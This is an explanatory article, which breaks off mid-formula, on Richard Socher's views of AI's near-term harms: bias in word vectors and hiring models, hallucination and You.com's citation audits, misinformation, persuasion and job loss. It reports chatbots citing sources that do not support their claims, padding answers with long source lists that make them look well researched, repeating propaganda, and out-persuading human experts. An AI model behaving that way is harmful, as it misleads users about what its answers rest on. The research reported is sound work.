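# Richard Socher on the near-term harms of AI: bias, false answers, job loss and misuse

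## 2017 to 2020: Socher names human bias as the real danger

Richard Socher is a German-American AI researcher and entrepreneur. Since 2017 he has argued publicly that AI will not wipe out humanity and that people should worry about its near-term harms instead. He first emphasized bias, a systematic tilt in an AI system's outputs for or against a group of people, which the system usually learns from its training data. He later put more emphasis on false answers, job loss and deliberate misuse.

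His field is natural language processing, the part of computer science that deals with human language. He took it up in Leipzig in 2003. In 2010, as a doctoral student at Stanford, he began publishing on neural networks for language, when few others in the field took them seriously. He then founded MetaMind, which the business-software company Salesforce bought in 2016, and became Salesforce's chief scientist. Later he founded You.com, which started as a search engine and now supplies web search to AI systems, and co-founded the investment fund AIX Ventures. The World Economic Forum's profile *Richard Socher* credits him with investing early in nine companies that reached billion-dollar valuations. Since 2026 he has run Recursive, which aims to build self-improving AI. It launched with $650 million at a valuation of $4.65 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Recursive Superintelligence raises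 $650M to build self-improving AI models* (2026). Two months later, Amazon (2026) announced a $410 million cloud-computing agreement with it.

Socher has a financial interest in how the public and lawmakers see AI risk. In *Amazing Answers*, a February 2024 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he complained that science-fiction scenarios were pushing Europe to over-regulate large models. Bias is a more comfortable danger for a software company to discuss, because customers can keep buying while the company works on it. This is a reason to check his examples, though it doesn't make him wrong.

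Socher played down the danger of runaway AI. He told Lashinsky (2017), in *Why At Least One AI Expert Isn’t Worried About AI taking Over*, that there was "no credible research path" to algorithms that set their own goals, and that biased data and a lack of diversity among AI's builders worried him more. In the 2024 interview, he put his P(doom), his estimate of the probability that AI ends or permanently disempowers humanity, at zero. His host, Nathan Labenz, objected that many tiny risks can add up to a sizeable one. Socher then changed the figure to "a tiny, tiny number", saying that anything can happen in five billion years.

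### The argument of the Fortune essay

In January 2018 Socher (2018), in *Fear of an AI Apocalypse Is Distracting Us From the Real Task*, turned the remark about bias into a full argument. It goes roughly like this:

1. Developers train AI on records of what people have written and decided, and some of those records are racist or sexist.
2. The system learns the prejudice along with everything else in the data.
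3. Once a company puts the system to work, it repeats the same tilt across millions of decisions.
4. People feel the result when they apply for a job or a loan, stand before a court or see a doctor.

Socher wrote that the system "amplifies" what it learns, which can mean two things. One is that the system spreads bias to more people, since a prejudiced program can affect every loan applicant, while a prejudiced loan officer affects hundreds. The other is that the system makes the bias itself stronger. His argument depends only on the first claim, and his examples support little beyond it.

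Socher also blurs the difference between women's share of approved loans and their approval rate, which matters more for the remedies. At Dreamforce, Salesforce's yearly conference, he described a bank that trains a program on its past loans to business founders. Only 5 per cent of the approved applications had come from women, so, as CIO quoted him, the program would learn that being a female founder is bad. That doesn't quite follow, because if women also made up 5 per cent of the applicants, the bank approved men and women at the same rate. The program would learn to mark women down only if the bank had rejected them more often than comparable men.

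In that case the data accurately record an unfair practice. Data can also include too few examples of a group. At the same event, Socher said his own team had wanted to build software to read emotions from faces but had only two stock images of happy old people, so the software might have classed old people as grumpy. More photographs would fix that, but more records from an unfair bank would only teach the program to copy the bank's unfairness more precisely.

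### Where his examples came from

Socher backed the argument with four cases, in a sentence or so each and without naming the studies.

The beauty contest was Beauty.AI, which ran online in 2016 and was judged by software. The Guardian, in a passage reproduced by Haverford College, reported that about 6,000 people from more than 100 countries sent in photographs, and that nearly all of the 44 winners were white, a handful were Asian and one had dark skin. Quartz's *When artificial intelligence judges a beauty contest, white people win* counted 36 white winners but put the number of entries at 600,000. Neither account gives a racial breakdown of the entrants, and the Guardian noted that most of them were white, so the size of the bias can't be calculated from these reports. The bias was probably real, though. Complex reported that the contest's chief science officer, Alex Zhavoronkov, attributed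 it to a shortage of people of colour in the data.

The photo-labelling case dates from 2015, when Google's new Photos app tagged the software developer Jacky Alciné and a friend, both Black, as "gorillas". According to the BBC's *Google apologises for Photos app's racist blunder*, Google said it was appalled, and one of its executives told Alciné that the company had taken steps to prevent it from happening again. PetaPixel's *Google’s Photos App is Still Unable to Find Gorillas* (2023) reported that the app could not find gorillas even in pictures of them. Google seems to have switched the label off and kept it off, which prevents the insult but doesn't show that the software can now distinguish people from gorillas.

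In his other two cases, Socher wrote that "a biased AI reviewing resumes" in one study preferred European-American names to African-American ones, and that AI in another study linked male names with careers, mathematics and science and female names with the arts. Both descriptions fit a single paper, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2017), but no AI reviewed résumés in that paper.

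People had reviewed the résumés in a 2004 experiment. The economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered 1,300 job advertisements with nearly 5,000 fictitious résumés, identical except for the names, and employers called back applicants with European-American names 50 per cent more often. Caliskan and colleagues took the names from that experiment and measured whether a language tool placed them nearer to pleasant or to unpleasant words. An earlier draft, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (2016), may explain the mix-up. In it, Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan explicitly treated nearness to pleasant words as a stand-in for a job interview, then wrote as though the tool had granted interviews. The published version dropped that wording.

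### How the bias test works

The tool was a set of word vectors: lists of numbers that represent words, so that words used in similar contexts lie close together. Caliskan and colleagues used GloVe vectors, and their reference for GloVe is a 2014 paper by Jeffrey Pennington, Richard Socher and Christopher Manning. Half of the evidence in the Fortune essay was therefore evidence about Socher's own invention, which the essay does not mention. (The fault was not peculiar to GloVe. The 2016 draft reports similar results for word2vec, a rival method, with vectors from a different body of text.)

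GloVe builds word vectors by counting how often words appear near each other. The version Caliskan and colleagues used counted words within a ten-word window across 840 billion words of web text, and gave each of 2.2 million distinct words a vector of 300 numbers. They measured how close two words are by the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

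They modelled their test on the Implicit Association Test from psychology, in which people sort words under time pressure and a faster pairing counts as a stronger association. Cosine similarity takes the place of speed. For a word $w$ and two sets of attribute words $A$ and $B$, the association is a difference between two averages:

$$s(w,A,B) = \text{mean}_{a \in A}\cos(w,a) - \text{mean}_{b \in B}\cos(w,b)$$

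A positive value means that $w$ lies nearer to the words in $A$. To compare two groups of target words, $X$ and $Y$, they took the gap between the groups' average associations and divided it by the standard deviation over all the target words together:

$$d = \frac{\text{mean}_{x \in X}\, s(x,A,B) - \text{mean}_{y \in Y}\, s(y,A,B)}{\text{std-dev}_{w \in X \cup Y}\, s(w,A,B)}$$

This $d$ is the effect size, and psychologists conventionally call 0.8 large. Its maximum is 2, which it reaches only if all the words in $X$ share one score and all the words in $Y$ share another, because the gap between the groups is then exactly two standard deviations.

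In the comparison of names with careers, $X$ is eight male names (John, Paul, Mike and so on) and $Y$ is eight female names (Amy, Joan, Lisa and so on). $A$ is eight career words, such as "executive" and "salary", and $B$ is eight family words, such as "home" and "wedding". The score for "Amy" is its average cosine with the career words minus its average cosine with the family words, and the other fifteen names are scored the same way. The result was $d = 1.81$, not far below the maximum. To check whether chance could produce such a gap, the test divides the sixteen names into two groups of eight in all 12,870 possible ways. The reported p-value was under 0.001, so at most 12 of these gave a bigger gap than the division into male and female names.

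Caliskan and colleagues compared European-American with African-American names, using pleasant and unpleasant words as the attributes, and found a $d$ of 1.41. With the names from the résumé experiment, $d$ was 1.50 or 1.28, depending on which list of pleasant words they used. It was also 1.50 for flowers against insects, a harmless comparison they ran as a check.

GloVe's score for names and careers is more than twice the 0.72 that people scored on the psychological test, but Caliskan and colleagues warn against comparing the two. The human figure measures variation among people and the GloVe figure measures variation among words, so the gap does not show that GloVe was more than twice as sexist. Because $d$ divides by the spread, it shows how cleanly the two groups separate, not how far apart they are. A $d$ of 1.5 does not measure how many job applicants a program built on these vectors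 would wrongly reject.

Another result complicates Socher's picture of biased data as contaminated. Caliskan and colleagues compared how strongly GloVe associates 50 occupations with women against the share of women in each occupation in the United States in 2015. The correlation was 0.90, so the vectors largely reflected the actual labour market. This information becomes a prejudice when a program uses it to judge an individual woman who wants to be an engineer. Correcting errors in the data won't remove it, because it reflects real differences in employment.

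### What he proposed to do about it

Socher offered four remedies in the Fortune essay. A year later, he added detail to some of them in *AI isn’t dangerous, but human bias is* (2019), which he wrote for the World Economic Forum's meeting in Davos. Salesforce later posted the article on its site.

Socher wanted companies to record where their data came from, how they gathered it and who collected it. This works well when the data has too few examples of some group. He says he refused to ship the emotion software until the team had checked it for every legally protected group, and such a check can catch a gap like having only two photographs of happy old people. Records help less when the data accurately reflects people's prejudices. Everyone knew that GloVe's text came from the web, but knowing this did not remove the prejudice in it.

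Next he asked for models whose inner workings people can inspect, so that they can find hidden bias. The word-vector test is a fair example, since Caliskan and colleagues found bias directly in the numbers. Finding bias doesn't remove it, though. The 2019 article describes a hypothetical bank that deletes race and gender from its loan data but keeps postal codes, which often reveal race in the United States. An applicant's name on a CV does the same.

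His third remedy was a new job, the "AI Monitor", who would check what goes into a system and what comes out. Of his four remedies, this one has held up best, although the law has given the work to auditors. New York City has required bias audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023, and the European Union's AI Act classifies recruitment software as high-risk and requires continuing monitoring. In June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, which sells screening software to employers, must face class-action claims of discrimination against Black, female and older applicants.

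Finally, Socher called for a more diverse workforce. He cited a figure from the education group Code.org that Black, Latin American and Native students made up 17 per cent of computer science majors, and praised Year Up, a programme that trains 4,000 low-income young adults a year. He reasoned that people who share one background miss bias that others would notice. His figures show that the field lacks diversity, but he gave no evidence that diverse teams build less biased systems. His reasoning still sounds plausible, since an older tester might well have spotted the grumpy-pensioner problem quickly.

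Caliskan-Islam and colleagues, whose research is Socher's best evidence, had doubts about this approach. Their 2016 draft described openness about algorithms and diversity among developers as useful and perhaps necessary, but said they "could not be sufficient" because the meanings of ordinary words contain the prejudice. They thought developers would have to compensate for it. The published paper recommends specifying which behaviour is acceptable and building that into the system. Nothing on Socher's list quite matches this recommendation, which is close to what AI companies later did.

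### Can AI be less biased than the people who make it?

Socher's boldest claim in the essay was that, although nobody can rid billions of people of prejudice, it should be possible to build AI that "operates with less bias than its creators". He had no way to show this in 2018, but researchers can now run the résumé experiment on language models and compare the results with those from humans.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) made the largest such comparison in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*. They took about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs in the United States and wrote pairs of applicants who were identical except for a distinctively Black or distinctively White name. Each of 14 language models, in the role of hiring manager, answered yes or no to a telephone interview for the applicants in 24,024 pairs. The human benchmark is a field experiment with about 83,000 applications to 108 large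 American companies, in which the companies favoured White names by 1.6 percentage points.

| Model | Gap by race, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Human employers | 1.6 towards White names |
| GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) | 2.12 towards White names |
| GPT-4o-mini (2024) | 0.61 towards Black names |
| Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 3.01 towards Black names |
| GPT-5.4-mini (2026) | 0.14 towards Black names, not significant |

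GPT-3.5 reproduced the human prejudice at about the same size, as Socher had predicted in 2018. Out of 24,024 pairs, it accepted only the White applicant in 953 and only the Black applicant in 443, a difference of 510 pairs, or 2.12 percentage points. None of the thirteen later models significantly favoured White names. Nine significantly favoured Black names, seven of them by less than the human gap of 1.6 points. The gender gap shifted in a similar way, from 1.92 points in favour of men with GPT-3.5 to as much as 5.80 points in favour of women with Claude 3 Haiku. GPT-5.4-mini showed no significant gap by race or gender.

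On this test, Socher was right that a machine can be less biased than human employers, and several already are. The comparison is rough because a gap in percentage points depends on how often the employer or model accepts applicants overall, and the evidence of change over time depends on a single model from 2023. Gao and colleagues think the reversal comes from the extra training that companies use to shape a model's behaviour after it has learned from web text, though they did not test this. If so, the companies corrected the behaviour but left the prejudice in the source text, and some overcorrected. A screener that marks down White applicants is still biased, including by Socher's definition.

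Names on otherwise plain CVs are also a fairly mild test. Six openly downloadable models did much worse in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), an experiment that varied the wording of the job advertisement. When the advertisement stressed drive and independence, the models gave women lower scores. When it used phrases that only hinted at exclusion, they gave non-White candidates much lower scores. The effect was between 0.65 and 0.76 on a scale where 0 means no difference and 1 means every comparison goes the same way. The researchers also ran the word test from 2017 on the models' internal representations and got effect sizes of 1.01 to 1.45 for gender, so the old associations persist. However, most of the bias in scoring came from explicit labels for the candidate's race or gender, which few real CVs include.

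The result can even depend on the choice of test. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes a replication by Vohra and Ravikiran, who fixed their analysis in advance and varied only the names on applications for jobs, loans and medical triage. None of their 36 planned comparisons remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests, and asking a model to rank candidates instead of rating them shifted the results about as much as the candidates' race or gender did. Employers who want to know whether a screening tool is fair probably have to test that tool with their own advertisements and instructions, which is roughly the job Socher had in mind for his AI Monitor.

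By February 2024 Socher was spending much less time on bias. He told The Cognitive Revolution that AI still picks up racism and sexism from the web, and he counted this among the "real problems right now", but after a few sentences he moved on to people who use AI to do harm on purpose.

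## 2022 to 2024: false answers and misinformation

The web text that gave language models their prejudices also contains many errors, but the models produce false statements that appear nowhere in it. Researchers use the term hallucination for a fluent statement that is false or has no source. Hallucination became a business problem for Socher in 2022, when You.com began putting language models into its search results. By early 2023 the company offered YouChat, a chatbot that answered questions in prose, and Socher treated its false answers as a fault that engineers could fix. He worried much less about misinformation, which is false information in circulation, including disinformation, which people spread on purpose.

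### Why language models make things up

A language model writes one word at a time (strictly, one fragment of a word). It computes a probability for every possible next word, and the program picks one of the likelier ones. During training, developers feed the model real text and penalize it according to the probability it gave to the word that actually came next:

$$\text{loss} = -\ln P(\text{next word} \mid \text{words so far})$$

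In his interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Socher gave the example of a sentence that begins "I was in New York City and driving north to". If the next word is "Boston", the loss is 1.2 if the model gave that word a probability of 0.3, and 4.6 if it gave it only 0.01. Training adjusts the model to lower the average loss, and the model has to learn some geography to predict this sentence well, since Boston is north of New York and Miami isn't.

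Models get many facts right this way, but the formula has no term for truth. Where the web repeats a mistake, a model lowers its loss by repeating it too. Rare facts cause a different problem. Suppose a user asks when some obscure chemist was born. The model has processed thousands of biographies, so it gives a high probability to a date coming next, but it spreads that probability over many possible dates. The program picks one anyway. The resulting sentence reads just like a correct one about Barack Obama, and the reader doesn't see the probabilities that would show the uncertainty.

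Arithmetic goes wrong for a similar reason. Socher found it "kind of ironic" that a model asked to multiply 5,600.3 by 365 performs billions of multiplications to predict plausible digits, and then gives the wrong answer. (The right one is 2,044,109.5.)

### What You.com built

Socher's main remedy was retrieval: fetching current documents and giving them to the model so that its answer can rest on them and cite them. As he described the system in February 2024, it worked roughly like this:

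1. The software decides whether the question needs a search at all. A love poem about the Bay Area doesn't.
2. It rewrites the question to include what the conversation has already established. If a user asks about Obama and then types "where was he born?", the search engine needs the name.
3. It searches You.com's own index of the web, which returns much longer extracts than the short snippets Google and Bing prepare for human readers.
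4. It puts the extracts into the model's prompt, and the model writes an answer.
5. It attaches citations. In the "research" mode, every sentence gets one or two.

Once retrieval has put a page with the chemist's date of birth in the prompt, that date becomes by far the most likely continuation. But the model is still predicting words, and it can misread the page, merge two pages or fall back on what it learned in training. The citations are meant to let readers catch such errors.

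For calculations, You.com's "genius" mode had the model write a short Python program, run it and report the output. In one demonstration it looked up a population figure, projected it forward at 2 per cent growth and drew a graph. This prevents arithmetic errors by the model because the computer does the calculation, but the model can still look up the wrong figure or write the wrong program.

Socher had been making promises about accuracy for a year by then. At the DLD conference in Munich in January 2023, he conceded that YouChat could hallucinate and told users to look for the citations. He also spoke of "maybe adding confidence meters", according to DLD's *The Goal Is to Be the Best Search Engine for You*. Such a meter would show some of the uncertainty that readers can't see in fluent prose. He didn't mention it in the 2024 interview, and in 2025 OpenAI was still working on ways for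 its models to signal uncertainty, The Decoder reported. Later in 2023 he told TIME that You.com limited errors by feeding the chatbot live data from trusted apps such as Wikipedia and Yelp. The magazine wrote that the chatbot's citations should leave a "digital paper trail" back to each fact's origin.

In February 2024, Socher said some of You.com's competitors "just randomly add numbers and citations to sentences", so a reader who clicks on a citation finds a page that doesn't mention the fact. Researchers had already tested You.com for the same fault.

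### Auditing the citations

Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, put 1,450 questions to each of four chatbots in February and March 2023. The questions ranged from old Google searches to essay topics from the entrance exam of All Souls College, Oxford. Human judges read the answers, opened the cited pages and scored two things. Citation recall is the share of an answer's factual sentences that their citations fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the sentence they are attached to. (Two citations that each support half of a sentence both count, provided that together they cover all of it.)

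For example, an answer about the Eiffel Tower might have four sentences. The first gives the year the tower opened and cites two pages that confirm the year. The second gives the tower's height and cites a page that doesn't mention it. The last two cite nothing. Only one of the four sentences is fully supported, so recall is 25 per cent. Two of the three citations support their sentences, so precision is 67 per cent. All four sentences may still be true, because the two scores measure only whether a reader can check the answer.

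| Chatbot, early 2023 | Citation recall (%) | Citation precision (%) | Usefulness, as rated by the judges (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 68.7 | 72.7 | 4.56 |
| NeevaAI | 67.6 | 72.0 | 4.48 |
| Bing Chat | 58.7 | 89.5 | 4.34 |
| YouChat | 11.1 | 63.6 | 4.62 |

YouChat came last of the four products on both measures. Only about one in nine of its sentences was fully supported by citations, and more than a third of the citations it gave were bad. Socher had told people to rely on the citations a month or two earlier, and he later found the same fault in his competitors' products.

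Accuracy is harder to score, because the judges have to know the answers. In Peskoff and Stewart's *Credible without Credit*, ten specialists assessed two models, which Liu and colleagues identify as ChatGPT and YouChat, on 100 expert-written questions. The specialists found the answers consistently coherent and concise, but mixed in accuracy.

YouChat was only a few months old at the time of that audit, and You.com did better in the next one. For *Search Engines in an AI Era*, Venkit, Laban and colleagues (2024) ran 303 questions through You.com, Perplexity and Bing's chatbot, and You.com finished slightly ahead overall. About two-thirds of its citations pointed to a page that supported the sentence, while more than half of Perplexity's did not. So Socher was right about at least one rival, though about a third of his own company's citations had the same defect. Around 30 per cent of You.com's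 statements had no support in any source it listed. All three engines also often cited the wrong page when another page on their list contained the fact, which is a failure of the citation software and has little to do with what the search found.

A year later, some of the same researchers studied "deep research" agents, which run many searches and write long reports. Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) gave five of these agents the same 303 questions in *DeepTRACE*.

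| Research agent, August 2025 | Relevant statements that no listed source supports (%) | Accurate citations (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 12.5 | 79.1 |
| Gemini | 53.6 | 50.3 |
| You.com | 74.6 | 72.3 |
| Copilot | 90.2 | 62.1 |
| Perplexity | 97.5 | 58.0 |

You.com's agent listed an average of 57 sources per answer but cited only a third of them. Its citations were the second most accurate of the five, yet three-quarters of its relevant statements were unsupported. The long source lists made its answers look better researched than they were.

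These percentages are probably good only for a rough ranking. An AI model decided whether each source supported each statement, and its verdicts correlated only moderately (0.62) with those of human checkers. The software also failed to open about 15 per cent of the links, so a statement that rested on a paywalled article could count as unsupported. Perplexity's figures are especially odd, because its reports averaged about six citations, more than half of them accurate, yet almost none of the relevant statements counted as supported. Most of the researchers in both audits worked at Salesforce, Socher's former employer, whose co-founder Marc Benioff has invested in You.com. That could have created a bias, though You.com still scored badly. GPT-5's result matters more for the remedy, because it suggests that retrieval can work much better than it did at You.com.

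Socher told Thought Economics that You.com, by then a supplier of search to other AI systems, wins on accuracy because "we really care", and that the company publishes comparisons that anyone can verify. In 2024 he explained that it ran such tests by taking a standard set of questions whose answers appear in known passages, discarding the passages, and checking whether the search engine found text that contained the answer. He said You.com beat Google and Bing on this test, and admitted that its long extracts were "almost cheating". The test is a sensible one for a search engine, but it doesn't cover the later stage in which the model writes an answer and cites sources, where the audits found many of the faults.

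### Which answer do people prefer?

In 2024 Socher also cited You.com's comparison of its default mode with Perplexity on 500 real user queries. Users preferred You.com's answer in 50 per cent of cases and Perplexity's in 30 per cent, and saw no difference in the other 20 per cent. That lead, 250 queries to 150, is too large to attribute to chance if each query was judged independently.

It shows that people liked You.com's answers but can't show that the answers were true, because people mostly search for things they don't know. Someone who doesn't know the chemist's birthday can't tell which of two dates is right, and will tend to choose the clearer or more complete answer, though both could be wrong.

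In the 2023 audit, chatbots rated more useful even tended to have lower citation precision. YouChat had the highest usefulness rating and the lowest precision, Bing Chat had the lowest rating and the highest precision, and the correlation across the four chatbots was −0.96. Four chatbots are a small sample, but Liu and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. Bing Chat stuck closely to the wording of its sources, so its citations usually supported its statements, but the copied text often didn't answer the question. When they asked what drives the evolution of society, it copied sentences about biological evolution. A chatbot that departs further from its sources can write a more satisfying answer that those sources support less well. To measure accuracy, You.com would have needed judges who looked up the facts and marked each of the 1,000 answers right or wrong.

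### When the sources are false

An accurate citation can also point to a source that makes a false claim. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and supplies data for AI safeguards, tests chatbots on false claims that are circulating in the news. According to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025), NewsGuard words its prompts as neutral questions, as questions that assume the claim is true, and as attempts to get around the model's safeguards.

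According to Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT vs Gemini vs Grok credibility study shows Google misleads less*, You.com repeated the false claim 33 per cent of the time in August 2025, the same rate as Grok. The rate was 10 per cent for Claude and 47 per cent for Perplexity, and the average for ten chatbots was 35 per cent. The published scores look like multiples of one-thirtieth, which suggests 30 prompts per chatbot and about ten failures for You.com, too small a sample to distinguish it from the average.

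The average had been 18 per cent a year earlier. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) attributes the rise to live web search, which Socher had recommended. Chatbots had previously declined 31 per cent of these prompts. With web access they declined none, and they drew on a web that propagandists had seeded with false stories. The headline omits a rise in correct answers from 51 to 65 per cent, which follows from NewsGuard's (2025) combined rates of false answers and refusals, 49 per cent in 2024 and 35 per cent in 2025. False answers took up a little over half of the share that refusals had held, and correct answers took up the rest. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much harm a false answer does compared with no answer. By January 2026 the average rate of false answers had fallen to just over 28 per cent for eleven chatbots, including You.com,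 according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026).

Socher would probably say that chatbots should be compared with a page of links, and on that comparison the evidence favours him. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), reporters and NewsGuard asked two questions about each of 15 false stories from Russia, China and Iran. Six popular chatbots with web access, not including You.com, debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. They failed less often than ordinary search engines, which NPR counted as failing when every relevant link on the first page repeated the falsehood. But the AI summaries at the top of search results did worse than the links, so adding a model to a search engine doesn't always improve it.

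The accuracy of AI answers depends heavily on the sources available to retrieve. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, told NPR about a working paper in which AI tools made more errors when dubious sources were plentiful and reliable ones scarce. Propagandists can create those conditions. According to The Decoder, the Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin sites, floods the web with stories for AI systems to pick up. In August 2025, six of ten chatbots repeated the network's false claim that the speaker of Moldova's parliament had likened Moldovans to a flock of sheep, though You.com was not one of the six.

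### Misinformation and persuasion

Socher gave such campaigns little weight. In February 2024 he told The Cognitive Revolution that he hadn't seen a "huge change" in misinformation or disinformation on the web because of language models. He recalled that OpenAI had once hesitated to release GPT-2, an early model, as too dangerous, and noted that far stronger models were now public and no apocalypse had followed. Although he had built a citation system to address false answers, he left it to the public to deal with misinformation. Discussing deepfakes, the convincing fake pictures, videos and voices that AI can make, he said people should have stopped trusting photos when Photoshop arrived and would "sadly" have to extend that distrust to video and voice.

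The supply of false material has grown. The Decoder reported that NewsGuard had flagged 966 AI-generated news sites in 16 languages by 2024, and NPR found that at least one pro-Kremlin site had used AI to publish more. Neither finding measures how many people read or believed the stories, so Socher may still have been right about their effect. But he was speaking only 15 months after ChatGPT appeared. In the same interview he said that none of the internet's early engineers foresaw foreign interference in elections. He meant that planning for distant AI dangers is futile, but his example also shows that an uneventful first year proves little about later harm.

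McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reported for NPR just before the American midterm elections that millions of Americans were asking AI about the vote and that chatbots got facts about voting wrong. In a Pew Research Center survey from earlier that year, about half of American adults said they used chatbots, and about 42 per cent of those users searched for information with them. Chatbots can make mistakes about voting without a propagandist or a fake video, so learning to distrust videos does not protect a voter from a wrong registration deadline. You.com set out to solve this problem of wrong answers.

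The chatbots also recommended candidates, which can sway a voter even if every fact is correct. Several experiments have measured AI's power to persuade, with or without falsehood. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people and found that AI systems changed minds more reliably than champion debaters and professional canvassers, even when the experts chose their topics, prepared in advance and stood to win £1,000. In the last experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children. The advantage seems to come from the amount of information a model can produce quickly, because coached experts matched the AI once it had to write at human speed and length. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla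 and Le (2026) found that leading models were also more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

Socher underestimated how persuasive AI could become. In 2024 he ridiculed the scenario in which a brilliant AI talks everyone into killing each other, arguing that if intelligence gave such power over people, the world would have different politicians. That scenario is still far-fetched, and persuading people to donate to charity is very different from persuading them to kill, but AI can now out-argue professional persuaders.

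General distrust is a poor defence against this kind of persuasion, because a chatbot can make a one-sided case using only true facts. People who trust no recordings will also dismiss genuine ones. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, gave NPR more practical advice, which was to ask the chatbot to go back over the evidence and sources because its second answer is usually better. NPR's experts also recommend reading the original sources, which You.com's citations were supposed to make easy.

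## 2020 to 2026: job loss and help for displaced workers

Socher takes job loss more seriously than misinformation. In February 2024, he predicted that AI would take over much of the work that people do at computers. He accepts that this will hurt some of those people, but he believes humanity will be better off in the end. His most detailed idea for sharing the gains dates from 2020, when he and his colleagues at Salesforce trained an AI to set taxes.

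### Which jobs he expects AI to take

Nathan Labenz of The Cognitive Revolution asked Socher how soon artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive. Socher replied that AGI used to mean a conscious machine more intelligent than all human beings, but that a more practical definition had caught on, in which AI can automate "80% of 80% of the jobs". He thought this was reasonable to expect, especially for jobs done entirely on a computer, and he agreed with those who expected AI to automate most repetitive work "in the next few years".

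Socher judged a job's risk mostly by whether there was data to train a model to do it. Software can record what an office worker types and clicks, and a model can learn the job from enough of these records. Nobody collects comparable data from plumbers, roofers or tyre fitters, so he thought those jobs were safe until someone had spent years gathering it. Rare cases also protect a job. He said AI might find 80 per cent of the problems in CT scans, but the rest include conditions that a radiologist may know only from a book, and there are too few scans of them to train on.

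If every job counts equally and AI does 80 per cent of the work in 80 per cent of them, it does 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 per cent of all work. But Socher also spoke of "80% effectiveness", which could mean that AI does the whole job four-fifths as well as a person, and few firms would keep an accountant who was only that good. If the claim covers only computer work, and such jobs made up half of all work (he gave no number), the total would fall to 32 per cent. The forecast is clearest about the order in which jobs would go, with repetitive office jobs long before roofing.

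In August 2025 he added another test, saying he expected AI to dominate any field in which a computer can check or simulate the results, including programming and mathematics (Juniper Networks, *Agentic AI and the Future of Intelligence with Richard Socher*, 2025). You.com was by then selling this kind of automation, and its customers had built over 90,000 AI agents. By Socher's criteria, AI should take over software engineers' work before almost anyone else's, because they work on computers, there is plenty of code to train on, and a computer can test what they write.

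### Painful transitions

Socher usually adds that new jobs will replace the old ones. At the DLD conference in early 2025, he told Keen On America that they would emerge at "higher levels of abstraction", presumably meaning that people will direct and check work they used to do themselves. The AI Monitor he proposed in 2018 would be an example. In April 2025, 20VC's podcast interview *Founder of You.com, Richard Socher* (2025) had the future of labour markets as its headline topic and also covered which jobs AI will and won't replace.

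He was more sombre in March 2026, when he told Thought Economics that such transitions can be painful and, in the wrong social conditions, violent. He recalled the Luddites, the English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s, and said similar reactions to AI had already begun. His example was illustrators, who could once charge $1,000 for a picture and now compete with images that any blogger can generate. He found their anger understandable and said people in their position need "social systems" to help them.

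Two months later, Socher (2026) sounded more impatient on X. He complained about "so much negative thinking and panic about AI" and predicted that everyone would be more productive "once it's settled", as with nearly every major technology before it.

Socher also warned that automation and abundance would leave "a void or vacuum of meaning" in *The Future Needs Better Marketing*, a welcome speech that he posted on his website. Most people get meaning from their jobs, he said, and many have given up religion without replacing it. He told Thought Economics that even people who hate their jobs find meaning in supporting their families. If so, government payments can replace their wages but not their role as providers. In the speech, he put this problem to the audience without offering a remedy.

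### An AI that sets taxes

The 2020 tax project is far more specific than anything Socher has said about social systems. In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2020), with Socher as a co-author, built a small simulated economy. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and learns to repeat the ones that earn a reward. It works roughly like this:

1. Four simulated workers move around a map, gather wood and stone, trade them and build houses for coins. Some earn more per house than others, so the skilled ones tend to build while the rest gather and sell.
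2. Each worker learns to maximize its own utility, which rises with coins and falls with labour.
3. A second learner, the planner, sets a tax rate for each income bracket. The simulation collects the tax and shares it out equally.
4. The workers adjust to the rates, the planner adjusts to the workers, and both keep learning over many simulated years.

The planner's reward is productivity multiplied by equality. Productivity is the total number of coins the workers earn. Equality comes from the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, rescaled to run from 0 when one worker has everything to 1 when all have the same:

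$$\text{equality} = 1 - \frac{N}{N-1}\,\text{Gini}, \qquad \text{Gini} = \frac{\sum_i \sum_j |x_i - x_j|}{2N \sum_i x_i}$$

Here $N$ is the number of workers and $x_i$ is what worker $i$ has after tax and transfers. If the four workers have 10, 20, 30 and 140 coins, the Gini coefficient is 0.5, equality is 0.33, and the score is 200 × 0.33, or about 67. If a heavier tax leaves them with 30, 35, 40 and 75, total output falls by a tenth, to 180, but equality rises to 0.74 and the score doubles to 133.

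This formula makes a strong political judgement. With four workers, it amounts to adding up their coins with a weight of 2 for the poorest, 4/3 and 2/3 for the next two, and 0 for the richest, so an extra coin for the richest worker adds nothing to the score. Many voters would disagree with that weighting, though others would find it about right.

Zheng and colleagues compared the planner with three baselines: no taxes, the American federal income-tax schedule, and a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez. The Saez formula gives the marginal rate, which is the tax on the next coin earned, at each level of income:

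$$\tau = \frac{1-G}{1-G+a\,e}$$

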